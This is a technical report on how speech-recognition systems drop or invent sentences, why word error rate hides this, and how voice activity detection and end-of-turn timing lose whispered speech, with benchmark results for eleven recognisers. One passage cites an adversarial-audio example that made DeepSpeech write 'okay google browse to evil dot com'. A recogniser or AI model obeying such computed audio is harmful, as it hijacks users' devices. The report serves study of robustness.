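# How speech-to-text models drop and invent sentences, and how difficult speakers expose it

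## How speech becomes text and how errors are counted

Speech recognition, or speech-to-text, is the automatic conversion of spoken language into writing. Dictation apps, live captions, meeting notes and voice assistants depend on it. A recogniser is the complete system, from the microphone to the finished text, and the model is the neural network inside it that turns sound into words. Most of a recogniser's mistakes are small, such as a misspelt name or a missing article, and a reader can often correct them from context.

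Other failures are larger and harder to notice. A recogniser can drop a whole sentence, or a short answer such as "no", and leave no gap in the text. It can also write sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. A single transcript can contain both failures. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* describes news broadcasts for which Google's Chirp 2 model invented whole paragraphs during musical interludes and left out spoken passages. The older Chirp model did neither. These observations come from particular recordings and don't include a failure rate, but they show that a newer model can be worse in both respects.

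Such failures can begin at several points between the microphone and the page, and the usual way of scoring recognisers hides many of them.

### From microphone to finished text

An example message, dictated at an ordinary speaking pace, has eleven sentences of ten words each and lasts about 45 seconds. One of the sentences is "Please do not give him the new tablets before Friday."

The microphone and its electronics measure the sound wave many thousands of times a second. Many recognisers then run a voice activity detector (VAD), a small model that classifies each short stretch of audio as speech or non-speech. An app can use that classification only to choose where to cut the recording, and still send all of it for transcription. It can also discard whatever the VAD classifies as non-speech, which saves computation and prevents text from appearing where nobody spoke. In *Beyond Word Error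 Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements with the same installation of Whisper, the open model that OpenAI released in 2022, and found that discarding audio made it miss a large share of whispered words.

Audio has to be cut because most models accept only short pieces. Whisper takes 30 seconds at a time, so the message is too long for it. *WhisperX* (2023), a system built around Whisper for long recordings, uses a VAD to find the speech, then cuts long stretches and merges short ones into pieces of about 30 seconds, with the boundaries at moments of least speech activity. A separate model then matches the words to the sounds and gives each word its time in the recording. In live use, the recogniser does not have the rest of the recording yet. It also needs end-of-turn detection, which decides when the speaker has finished and the text becomes final. Hosted services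 usually make that decision on the provider's servers. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an outside tester cannot tell whether the service's speech detection or its model lost a missing word.

Whisper prepares each piece of audio in a fairly typical way, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The software converts the audio to 16,000 samples a second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, the first half of the model, turns these columns into vectors that summarise each moment in the context of the sound around it. It produces one vector for every two columns, so a 30-second piece becomes 1,500 vectors. The decoder then produces the text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

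The recogniser then joins the pieces. Whisper's decoder writes timestamps among the words, and when a phrase runs past the end of the 30-second window, it writes only the phrase's starting time, and the next window begins there. If a timestamp is too late, the next window can skip speech that has not been transcribed. The last step is formatting, which adds punctuation and capital letters and changes "seven" to "7". Some services also offer a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts, so some words may be left out deliberately.

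### How the model chooses its words

The models differ mainly in how they get from encoder vectors to text, and the difference decides what can go wrong.

Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed the transducer for the situation in which nobody knows beforehand which stretch of sound belongs to which symbol, or how many symbols there will be. One network reads the audio and yields a vector f for every time step t. Another network reads the text written so far and yields a vector g for every position u in that text. Each vector contains one score for every possible token and one for a "blank", which means that the model writes nothing. The model adds the two sets of scores and turns the sums into probabilities:

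Pr(k | t, u) = exp(f_t[k] + g_u[k]) / Σ exp(f_t[k′] + g_u[k′])

Here k is one symbol, and the sum in the denominator runs over all symbols. *Multi-blank Transducers for Speech Recognition* (2022) describes the process as a path across a grid. A blank moves the path one step forward in the audio, a token moves it one place forward in the text, and the path ends when the audio ends. Many paths can produce the same text because the blanks can fall in different places, so the text's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of those paths.

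Suppose that a spoken "no" lasts four audio steps, and that at each step the model gives the blank a probability of 0.7 and the word 0.3. Once it has written the word, it writes only blanks. The probability of an empty transcript is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.24, which leaves 0.76 for "no". Yet a decoder that takes the most likely symbol at each step picks the blank four times and produces an empty transcript. A beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Graves used one and found that he had to correct the scores for length because the search otherwise favoured short outputs too strongly.

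According to Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, transducers dominate commercial live transcription, since each step needs only the current audio frame and the text so far. (This requires an encoder that does not look ahead. The encoder in Graves's original version read the audio in both directions.)

Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper generate text one token at a time, without stepping through the audio. Before each token, the decoder uses a mechanism called attention to compute a weighted mixture of the encoder vectors, and the weights determine which part of the audio influences that token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the audio and all the earlier tokens. The decoder stops when it produces an end-of-text token. It may do so before it has covered all of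 the audio, or it may keep writing after the speaker has stopped.

Radford and colleagues aptly call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". During training, they sometimes gave it the preceding transcript, in the hope that context would help with unclear sound. They also trained it to output a special no-speech token for segments without speech. Early versions added plausible names for the people talking, almost always the wrong ones. Many training transcripts named the speaker, so the model learned to produce names even though 30 seconds of sound rarely reveal who is talking. A short round of further training on transcripts without these names fixed the problem. Invented text like this comes from patterns in the training transcripts and has no support in the recording.

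Many newer recognisers use a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue written text, as the decoder. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes a design in which the encoder processes the sound and the LLM generates the text. A projector usually connects the two. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) explains that an encoder produces many more vectors than the text has words, so the projector shortens the sequence and converts its vectors into the kind the LLM uses for text. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) places the converted audio before the text tokens, and the LLM continues from there.

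Such a system may also need a written instruction. The base model in *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* (2026) receives the prompt "Transcribe speech to text" along with the audio, and its training changes only the projector, not the encoder or the LLM. An LLM decoder can stop early or run on, just as Whisper's can, and it has learned from much more text that it can draw on when it runs on.

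### Difficult speakers and computed sound

Clear, fluent speech seldom brings these failures out. Two kinds of difficult input do so more often, and they have different origins.

An adversarial speaker is a person whose speech is hard for a recogniser to transcribe, whether out of habit, because of a medical condition or on purpose. People who whisper, stutter, pause for a long time mid-sentence or switch between languages all count, and most of them intend no harm. Adversarial audio is sound that an algorithm has computed to change what a recogniser writes. Language Log's *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text* gives an example against Mozilla DeepSpeech, an open recogniser. In the original recording, a speaker says "without the dataset the article is useless". DeepSpeech transcribed the altered recording as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

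The phrase "adversarial speaker" has no settled meaning, so this report uses a working definition. Researchers combine the two words in several unrelated ways. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) uses them for speech altered to defeat voice identification, regardless of what is said. *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes a training method that sets the recognition network against a second network that identifies the speaker. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) uses "adversarial" for difficult listening conditions and artificially degraded speech.

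Test results also support treating human speech and computed sound separately. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tested models against ordinary disturbances and against attacks computed for the particular recording. Whisper, Canary and Parakeet coped best with the ordinary disturbances, but the Wav2Vec models, which were mediocre on those, withstood the attacks better. A good result on one kind of difficulty is therefore weak evidence about the other.

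### Counting errors word by word

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). Testers prepare a correct text, the reference, and a program lines the transcript up with it word by word. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. If S, D and I are the numbers of each, and N is the number of words in the reference, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

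Usually there are many ways to line up two texts, and the program takes one with the fewest edits, known as a Levenshtein alignment. It finds this by filling in a table. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the transcript. Along the edges, d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, since one of the texts is empty there. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

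d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The options are a deletion, an insertion, or a pairing of two words, where c is 0 if the words match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a patient says "I did not take it" and the transcript reads "I did take it". The alignment with the fewest errors contains one deletion, so the WER is 1/5, or 20%. A transcript that reads "I did not take them" would also have a WER of 20%.

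The calculation uses only the number of edits, not sound, time or meaning. This gives odd results for the 110-word message if the invented sentence is "Thank you all for watching and see you next time".

| What happened to the message | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong words, scattered | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| One sentence missing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.1% |
| One invented sentence added | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9.1% |
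| The invented sentence replaces the one about the tablets | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| One sentence missing near the start, one invented at the end | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18.2% |

Mansoor and colleagues use an eleven-sentence message to show that a 9% word error rate can mean either small errors scattered through the text or one lost sentence in an otherwise perfect transcript. The rate is even more misleading when an invented ten-word sentence replaces a real one of the same length. Losing one sentence and inventing another could be counted as ten deletions and ten insertions, or twenty edits. But word error rate is based on the smallest possible number of edits, so the replacement counts as ten substitutions and gets the same score as ten scattered slips.

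A more plausible invented sentence can result in an even lower WER. If the transcript reads "You can give him all the usual tablets on Monday", the words "give him", "the" and "tablets" count as correct, leaving seven edits. The WER for the message falls to 6.4%, although the instruction is now the opposite of what the speaker meant.

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) compared models trained on mismatched audio and transcripts with a normally trained one, and concluded that WER does not separate sound-alike mistakes from hallucinations. *HALAS* (2026) is a collection of transcripts in which human annotators marked invented text. They found it in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances, depending on the model. These rates come from very difficult audio and are a poor guide to everyday use. WER could not reliably identify the invented passages unless they were extremely long,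 with WERs of 200% and above.

WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit to the number of extra words a recogniser can output. But a very high WER does not prove that the recogniser has invented anything. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) tests a recogniser on a Kurdish variety it had not been adapted to. Even after spelling differences were reduced, the WER was 97.85%, and two thirds of the edits were substitutions. The output was only slightly shorter than the reference, so a transcript can have a plausible length and still be mostly wrong.

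The error count also depends on the reference transcript. Testers normally remove differences in punctuation and spelling before scoring, and Radford and colleagues found that this cut WER by up to half on some datasets. The reference may include every word spoken or only what the speaker meant to write. Insertions can be counted as invented text only if it includes every word, because otherwise some of them may be real speech. Mansoor and colleagues scored English dictations against both kinds of reference. On recordings from a quiet room, extra words in the output of Google's Gemini fell from 3.7% to 1.6% of the total when the reference included the reader's repeats and self-corrections, so more than half of the apparent insertions were real speech. For another service, ElevenLabs, the figure fell only from 8.1% to 5.7%.

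On a recording with no speech, N is zero, so WER is undefined. Testers who average WER over clips must leave these out. Testers who pool the words from all clips can keep them, but a few invented sentences then barely change the score because the other recordings contribute thousands of correct words.

### Counting runs, and counting silence

The simplest remedy is to report deletions and insertions separately. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of clinical speech in India, does this and finds that some systems drop many words while others add many. In Kannada, deletions reached 84% for Google's recogniser, while a recogniser called Sarvam had insertion rates of 39.15% in Hindi and 36.87% in English. The study treats such insertion rates as a usual sign of hallucination. That is reasonable for rates this high, though the rate alone cannot prove hallucination. Separate counts also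 help when error rates are low. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, a self-hosted Whisper and AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro had WERs of 8.3% and 8.2% on quiet English, but Whisper missed more words and added fewer.

Totals still do not show whether twenty deletions are twenty lost articles or two lost sentences. For that one has to look at runs. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), by the developers of a transducer-based recogniser called Universal-1, defines three rates per hour of audio:

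- The omission rate counts runs of at least N consecutive deletions.
- The fabrication rate counts runs of at least N consecutive insertions or substitutions.
- The hallucination rate counts runs of at least N consecutive errors of any kind, omissions included, which is a wider use of the word than most researchers make.

Here, N is the minimum length of a run, not the number of words in the reference. If N is five, the missing sentence in the worked example counts as one omission and the ten scattered errors count as none.

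The developers applied these rates to 146 hours of English. The average WERs of the three models on largely the same material were close, at 7.6% for Universal-1, 8.1% for Canary-1B and 8.4% for Whisper large-v3. Universal-1 nevertheless produced 41% fewer fabrications of five words or more. It had 21% fewer omissions than Whisper but 10% more than Canary, and the order of Universal-1 and Canary reversed once the minimum rose to six words. A ranking can therefore depend on the minimum length chosen, so testing at a single threshold is not enough. The developers credit both the transducer design and their filtering of bad training transcripts. Because the models differ in both respects, the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The developers were also testing their own product.

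Counting runs of errors also has limits. When an invented sentence replaces a lost one, it raises the fabrication rate but not the omission rate, because there are no deletions to count. The plausible replacement about Monday raises neither, because words that match by chance break its errors into runs of three words or fewer. Long runs of substitutions can also be ordinary misrecognition, and must often be in speech as hard as the Kurdish recordings. A run of fifty words also counts only once, the same as a run of five. Someone therefore has to read the passages, or at least measure their length.

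Clips without speech need a separate measure, the share for which a model writes any text. The same developers took 200 clips of ambient sound from each of two public collections, after excluding categories likely to contain human voices. Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 100% of one set and 99.5% of the other, Canary-1B for every clip, and Universal-1 for about 10%. Much of this output was only a short word or a string of symbols. If only outputs of ten or more characters count, Whisper's shares drop to 35% and 39.5%, and Canary's to 1.5% and 14%. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the model wrote. Mansoor and colleagues tested only ten such clips, but they report both the share and the text. OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

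The corresponding measure for lost utterances is the share of clips containing speech for which the model returns no text. In the Kurdish test, this was 75 of 1,722 segments, or 4.4%, which can't be calculated from the WER. This share is best reported with the share of silent clips that produce text, because a recogniser that never writes anything would score perfectly on silence. Running a VAD before the model can prevent much of the text on silent clips, but Universal-1's developers warn that an aggressive VAD may also remove speech.

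## Speech lost before it reaches the model

A recogniser can lose a sentence before its model processes any of the sound. When an application discards speech that its voice activity detector (VAD) mistook for silence, no later step can recover the words, though the model may still transcribe the rest perfectly.

### How a detector separates speech from silence

A VAD works on short windows of sound. Silero VAD, a widely used open detector, takes 512 samples at a time, which is 32 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second. Its neural network gives each window a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the window contains speech. Other detectors use windows of similar length. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of microphones in assisted living, runs Silero alongside the WebRTC detector, which takes 30 milliseconds at a time, and a SpeechBrain detector,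 which produces a score every 10 milliseconds.

The software then turns the scores into segments with a beginning and an end. Praat's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for a speech-analysis program, gives the rules for one version of the detector. With the standard settings, they are:

1. A segment begins at the first window that scores above 0.5.
2. It continues while the scores stay above a lower threshold, 0.35, so a brief dip inside a word doesn't end it. It ends once the scores have stayed below 0.35 for 0.1 seconds.
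3. The software deletes any segment that is not longer than 0.25 seconds.
4. It merges segments that are less than 0.2 seconds apart.
5. It extends each segment by 0.03 seconds on both sides.

The order of these steps can remove short answers from the transcript. If someone says "no" quickly and the scores stay high for seven windows, or 224 milliseconds, the software deletes the segment at step 3, before merging or padding could lengthen it.

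Lowering the first threshold keeps more quiet speech but also lets more noise through. The right value depends on what the application does with the windows outside the segments, and Mansoor and colleagues give exact rules for the two arrangements they tested.

When their program uses the VAD only for cutting, it waits until it has sent at least five seconds of audio, then cuts at the next pause of 544 milliseconds (17 windows). It always cuts before 30 seconds. Every sample reaches the model, so a wrong VAD score can misplace a cut but cannot delete audio.

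When the program discards silence, it starts sending audio once the score rises above 0.5, and includes the 96 milliseconds before that point. It sends at most 512 milliseconds of any pause. If two seconds of soft speech score below the threshold, the program treats them as a pause, and about a second and a half of speech never reaches the model.

### Why a whisper resembles noise

In ordinary speech, the vocal folds vibrate during vowels and many consonants. This gives the sound a regular period and concentrates its energy at the pitch of the voice and at multiples of it, known as harmonics. A whisper has no regular period or harmonics because the vocal folds don't vibrate, and turbulent air produces the sound instead. *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025) draws on magnetic resonance imaging to explain that the structures above the vocal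 folds narrow, move lower and press against them, which prevents the vibration. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Models for Automatic Whispered Speech Recognition* (2024) compares normal and whispered speech from one person. The whisper is quieter, and its energy is spread more evenly across the frequencies.

Whispered words stay intelligible because the mouth and tongue still shape the sound. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. A whisper still has formants, although *Quartered Chirp Spectral Envelope for Whispered vs Normal Speech Classification* (2024) describes them as weaker, broader and higher in frequency. A good model can therefore transcribe a whisper that a detector has rejected. According to the same paper, many people who have had their larynx removed can only whisper, so they face this problem every day.

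Detectors that separate speech from noise struggle with whispers. *A processing framework to access large quantities of whispered speech* (2023), which extracts whispers from recordings made to relax listeners, gives two reasons: a whisper is acoustically close to noise, and it is quiet relative to its background.

Whether a detector recognizes whispering as speech also depends on how it works. *MaskCycleGAN-based Whisper to Normal Speech Conversion* (2024) uses a simple detector that measures the share of a window's energy in the frequency band of speech, with a threshold of 0.6 for normal speech and 0.2 for whispers. TEN, the developer of a competing open detector, describes the older WebRTC detector as pitch-based, and a whisper has no pitch. Silero's scores come from a trained network, so they depend on its training audio. That audio covers more than 100 languages, according to The Gradient's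 *one voice detector to rule them all*, but it may not include much whispering.

Whispers can disappear even before the VAD. *NasoVoce* (2026), which describes a microphone worn on the nose, reports a test of Voice Isolation, a feature of Apple's AirPods Pro that separates the wearer's voice from other sound. The feature worked for normal speech but did not capture whispers at all, so no change to the recogniser could recover them.

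Other unusual speech carries a similar risk. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024), about a collection of disordered English speech, describes how the curators tried two ready-made VADs to find empty recordings. The curators decided not to use a VAD to prepare the data, and considered a detector trained on impaired speech a better solution than a more permissive one.

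### How the end of a turn costs words

End-of-turn detection usually relies on a timer that starts when the VAD no longer detects speech. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Trade-off Was in the Labels*, put typical timeouts at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds and argue that no single value works, because pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between turns. In one of their examples, a caller dictates a phone number in groups of digits, and a 0.7-second timer ends the turn twice before the number is complete. Yet raising the timer to one second still keeps a person waiting after they say "I'm still here."

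An early end of turn loses the rest of the sentence if the application closes the microphone or acts on the text at once. If the recogniser keeps transcribing, the rest appears in a new segment. *Building Accurate Low Latency ASR for Streaming Voice Search* (2023) reports that early endings cut off 2.24% of search requests, always at a pause. In just over half of these, the missing speech usually contained details that could have improved the results.

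An average like this is a poor guide to results for people who pause often. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested Apple's speech recognition with 41 people who stutter, and the system cut off more than half of the utterances early for 7 of them. Its end-of-turn model judged whether a speaker had finished from the length of the silence and the chance that the latest word was the last one, but it had learned to do this from the speech of the general population.

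A cut can also leave a sentence that looks complete but has a different meaning. If the speaker in the earlier example pauses after "Please do not give him the new tablets" and the turn ends there, "before Friday" is lost, and an instruction to wait becomes an instruction never to give the tablets.

Li and Shi trained a small recogniser to detect the end of a turn from the words as well as the silence. Its training examples mark an ending only where the words so far form a complete thought and at least 0.3 seconds of silence have followed. In their test, it detected 97% of turn endings with a median delay of 0.39 seconds and produced 0.3 false endings per minute of speech. They call it a research prototype, trained on about 20,000 synthesised examples. An application that stops at the first ending would still lose "before Friday", because the words before the pause already form a complete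 thought. Li and Shi accept such cases and let the remaining words become a second segment.

They also found that test clips can make a recogniser look worse at detecting the end of a turn than it would be in live use. Many speech collections consist of clips that stop at the last word, whereas a live microphone keeps recording the silence that follows. One version of their recogniser detected only 10% of turn endings on such clips, but detected all of them after they added a second of silence to each clip.

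Words can go missing even when the speaker has finished. A transducer outputs only blanks during silence, so some systems end the turn after enough blanks in a row. But a transducer often outputs a word some time after the speaker has said it, and it outputs blanks during that delay too. If the delay contains enough blanks, the turn ends before the last word appears.

*Improving endpoint detection in end-to-end streaming ASR for conversational speech* (C, Durai et al., 2025) measured how end-of-turn detection affects word error rate (WER) on 19 telephone calls. The model produced one encoder vector every 40 milliseconds, and a turn ended after 200 milliseconds of silence, or five vectors. Without end-of-turn detection, the WER was 21.92%. Detecting the end of a turn by counting the model's blank outputs raised it to 24.4%, and only about a third of the endings detected were correct. A small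 speech detector that used the encoder's vectors raised that share to three quarters and lowered the WER to 23.0%.

In a further experiment, the model learned to write a special token after every word, and a turn could end only after that token. The WER fell from 25.6% with blank counting to 21.4%, the same as this model's WER without end-of-turn detection. However, this method found only 65.6% of the true endings on time, against 83.0% for the silence rule alone. Waiting longer also worked, and at a delay of about 600 milliseconds every method came close to the WER without end-of-turn detection. A voice assistant that replies quickly therefore runs a greater risk of losing the last word than a dictation app that can wait.

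### Eleven recognisers and a whispering reader

The fullest evidence on how current services handle whispering comes from a dictation test that Mansoor and colleagues ran between 1 October and 5 November 2026. They tested eleven systems. Two are open models that they hosted themselves (Whisper Large V3 and Qwen3-ASR), and nine are commercial services from Meta, Google, Deepgram, AssemblyAI (two versions), Zoom, ElevenLabs and OpenAI (two services).

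One team member read aloud 106 English messages written to resemble emails, chats, notes and instructions to AI assistants. The speaker recorded 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. A program then played each recording to each system in small chunks at the speed of speech, as a microphone would. Only text that the system had finalized counted.

The three conditions use different messages, so this part of the test can compare systems within a condition but cannot measure precisely how much whispering worsens transcription. Sixteen messages from one reader is also a very small sample. To address both problems, the team played the systems 428 normal and 428 whispered clips from EARS, a public collection in which 107 speakers read the same passage normally and in a whisper in a sound-proofed studio.

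The table gives WER in per cent, except for the last column, which is the share of whispered EARS words missing from the transcript. The EARS scores are lower than the dictation scores partly because they ignore differences in spelling and number format.

| System | Dictation, quiet | Dictation, whispered | EARS, normal | EARS, whispered | EARS, whispered words missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
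| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 8.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 12.8 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 8.3 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 9.5 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
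| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2 | 30.5 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 9.0 | 30.9 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Zoom Scribe | 7.4 | 34.7 | 0.9 | 25.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 13.6 | 46.6 | 1.1 | 32.0 | 30.6 |

On quiet dictation, Zoom and GPT-Live-Transcribe have similar error rates, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered dictation, Zoom's error rate is about four times as high, at 34.7% against 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from missing words. Zoom left out 28% of the words spoken, and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 10 to 52 percentage points, so Zoom clearly does worse on whispers, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

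Qwen, Zoom and the two AssemblyAI models each left out between 26% and 32% of the whispered words in the dictations. No other system left out more than 3%. The losses were concentrated in particular messages. Each of these four systems had a word error rate of at least 50% on five or six of the 16 whispered messages, and lost almost all of between two and four of them.

The transcripts were also missing words in different places. Both AssemblyAI models lost the last three or more words of four messages, while Zoom didn't lose the ending of any. Qwen dropped stretches from any part of a message, including the start.

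EARS confirms that these four systems lose whispered words with many speakers. AssemblyAI missed 7.3% of words, a much smaller share than with the single reader. Self-hosted Whisper missed 10.4%, up from 1.8% in the whispered dictations. That is more than AssemblyAI missed in EARS, although the difference between the two systems is within chance. The EARS results therefore don't support the clean division into good and bad systems that the 16 dictations seemed to show.

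The EARS averages also hide large differences between speakers. Whispered speech had a WER of 20% or more for 45 of the 107 speakers with Zoom and 56 with Qwen, but for none with Gemini, Meta, ElevenLabs or either OpenAI service.

Some of these scores may overstate the models' accuracy. Everyone in EARS reads the Rainbow Passage, a well-known text in speech research, and a model trained on it could fill in words it cannot make out. Most of the speakers are native speakers of American English, and nobody in either set is composing a message as they speak. The results also describe the services as they were in autumn 2026, accessed from one location and mostly with default settings.

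Settings can affect accuracy. GPT-Live-Transcribe has a delay option, which the researchers set to "low" for the main results after trying "low" and "minimal" on 50 of the English test clips. With "minimal", the WER on whispered speech rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, and the text arrived no sooner. Both figures are far below Zoom's.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. They work at a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own speech recognition model, and has business relationships with some of the providers in the test. None of those providers funded the work. The team has released its code, the English recordings and the transcripts, so others can check the scores.

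### Nine ways to run Whisper

Because Whisper is open, the same team could vary how the audio is handled before it reaches the model. They compared nine setups, with two on one deployment of Whisper Large V3, four on another, and three on OpenAI's hosted versions. OpenAI does not disclose which version of Whisper it runs, so the last three may differ in the model as well as in the audio handling. In the table, error rates are WER in per cent, and the wait is the median time from the end of the audio to the final text.

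| Arrangement | Treatment of the audio | Quiet | Whispered | EARS, whispered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment, VAD on | Silero discards silence, then the server runs its own speech detection | 8.7 | 80.7 | 42.9 | 395 ms |
| First deployment, VAD off | The server receives all audio and still runs its own speech detection | 9.5 | 61.1 | 32.8 | 360 ms |
| Second deployment, Silero cuts | The model receives all audio | 8.3 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 361 ms |
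| Second deployment, Silero discards | The model receives only what Silero passes | 8.0 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 385 ms |
| Second deployment, TEN cuts | The model receives all audio | 7.8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 390 ms |
| Second deployment, TEN discards | The model receives only what TEN passes | 7.2 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 395 ms |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | OpenAI's streaming service receives all audio | 8.2 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 735 ms |
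| Whisper-1 | The app uploads the whole recording at the end | 5.5 | 7.7 | not tested | 1,850 ms |
| Whisper-1 in pieces | Silero cuts, and the app skips pieces without detected speech | 6.5 | 23.4 | not tested | 1,550 ms |

The second deployment gives the clearest comparison because the model and server stay the same. WER on whispered speech is 10.1% when Silero only splits the audio and 51.4% when it also discards some, with 44.6% of the words missing. On EARS, the same change raises WER by 26.8 points (interval 21.3 to 32.2). The number of speakers with a WER of 20% or more grows from 20 to 62. Discarding audio did no harm on quiet dictation, so a developer who tested only normal speech would have no reason to suspect a problem.

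The result was very different when TEN VAD decided which audio to discard. Whispered WER was 10.7%, almost the same as when the model received everything. On EARS it was 14.4%, compared with 11.5% when all the audio was sent with Silero cuts, but that difference could be due to chance. TEN and Silero produced different results because, at a threshold of 0.5, TEN classified 79% of the 32-millisecond windows in the whispered dictations as speech, while Silero classified 37%.

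An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this gap. WaveKat, a software package that includes both detectors, tests them on 30 recordings from standard speech collections. Silero detected 93.8% of the speech in those recordings and TEN detected 91.5%, so Silero appeared slightly more sensitive.

Mansoor and colleagues tried lowering the threshold, but even at 0.2, Silero's WER on whispered speech fell only to 41.1%. The detector still classified just 52% of the windows as speech, and the rest scored below 0.2. TEN's WER stayed between 10.0% and 10.7% at every threshold. The researchers ran each setting only once, on 16 messages, but the gap between the detectors is far too wide for small variations to matter.

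However, TEN was much more likely than Silero to classify other people's background conversation as speech, and the researchers did not test what Whisper writes when it receives that audio. On recordings without speech, using Silero to discard audio also prevented more invented text than using TEN.

The first deployment shows that an application can have more than one speech detector in its audio path, so switching off the one its developers control may not be enough. Its client used Silero to discard silence, and it sent no audio at all for two of the 16 whispered messages. Switching Silero off reduced whispered WER from 80.7% to 61.1%, still very high. The server also ran speech detection, with a threshold of 0.7 that the team could not change. They did not measure how much speech it removed, and the two deployments differ in other ways too, so the cause of the remaining errors is unproven.

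Whisper-1, which received each dictation as a complete recording, had the lowest WER of the nine on both quiet and whispered messages, but its median wait was nearly two seconds. When the app uploaded the recording in pieces and skipped those in which Silero detected no speech, whispered WER tripled to 23.4%, and the wait was only 300 milliseconds shorter.

### Where the hosted services lose words

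The server's speech or end-of-turn detection might have dropped the words missing from the Qwen, Zoom and AssemblyAI transcripts. To test this, Mansoor and colleagues changed the detection settings and replayed the 16 whispered dictations.

Most of Qwen's missing words were lost because of the settings of the speech detector in front of it. The researchers ran the model on their own server, lowered the detector's threshold to 0.3, made it wait for two seconds of silence and added 300 milliseconds of padding around speech. Missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. WER on quiet and fan-noise messages did not rise, and the system still wrote nothing on ten recordings without speech. Qwen can therefore transcribe most whispered words when it receives them, and its poor scores in the main table are largely due to this particular installation. Because the experiment changed all three settings at once,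 we can't tell which one mattered most.

Changing how turns end recovered very few of the words missing from AssemblyAI's transcripts, although the lost endings look like turns that ended too early. The session may have closed before the last turn became final, so the team forced the turn to end first. Universal-3.6 Pro missed 25.7% of the words before this change and 25.6% after it. With end-of-turn detection off, Universal-3.6 Pro missed 22.7% and Universal-3.5 Pro missed 25.7%.

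When the team made Zoom wait for five seconds of silence instead of 0.6 before ending a segment, missing words fell from 27.6% to 21.2%. Early segment endings may therefore explain part of Zoom's loss, but most of it remained.

The AssemblyAI and Zoom services could have lost the whispers before, inside or after the model, so these results do not establish that the models are bad at transcribing whispers. A service may have a separate speech detector, which customers cannot adjust, that removes the whisper before the model runs. The model could also receive the whisper and write nothing, or a later step could delete uncertain text. All of these would produce the same transcript. Mansoor and colleagues count the loss as a recognition error, but they define recognition to include any speech detection inside the service. Each provider could check whether speech detection caused the loss by running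 its model on the same recordings with all such detection switched off.

Words also go missing when no audio is discarded. The second Whisper deployment received all of the EARS audio and still missed 10.4% of the whispered words. Replacing Silero with TEN, which was used only to choose where to cut the audio, reduced this to 8.6%, so the position of the cuts accounts for some of the loss. The rest happened after the audio reached the server.

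## Sentences dropped inside the model

A model can leave out speech even when it has received all the audio. Google researchers documented this in two studies of transducers, in 2019 and 2020. Those models are now outdated, and a later transducer, Universal-1, made fewer omissions than Whisper. But the Google researchers had trained their models themselves, so they could trace the missing words to one part of the network.

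### Models trained on a few seconds of speech

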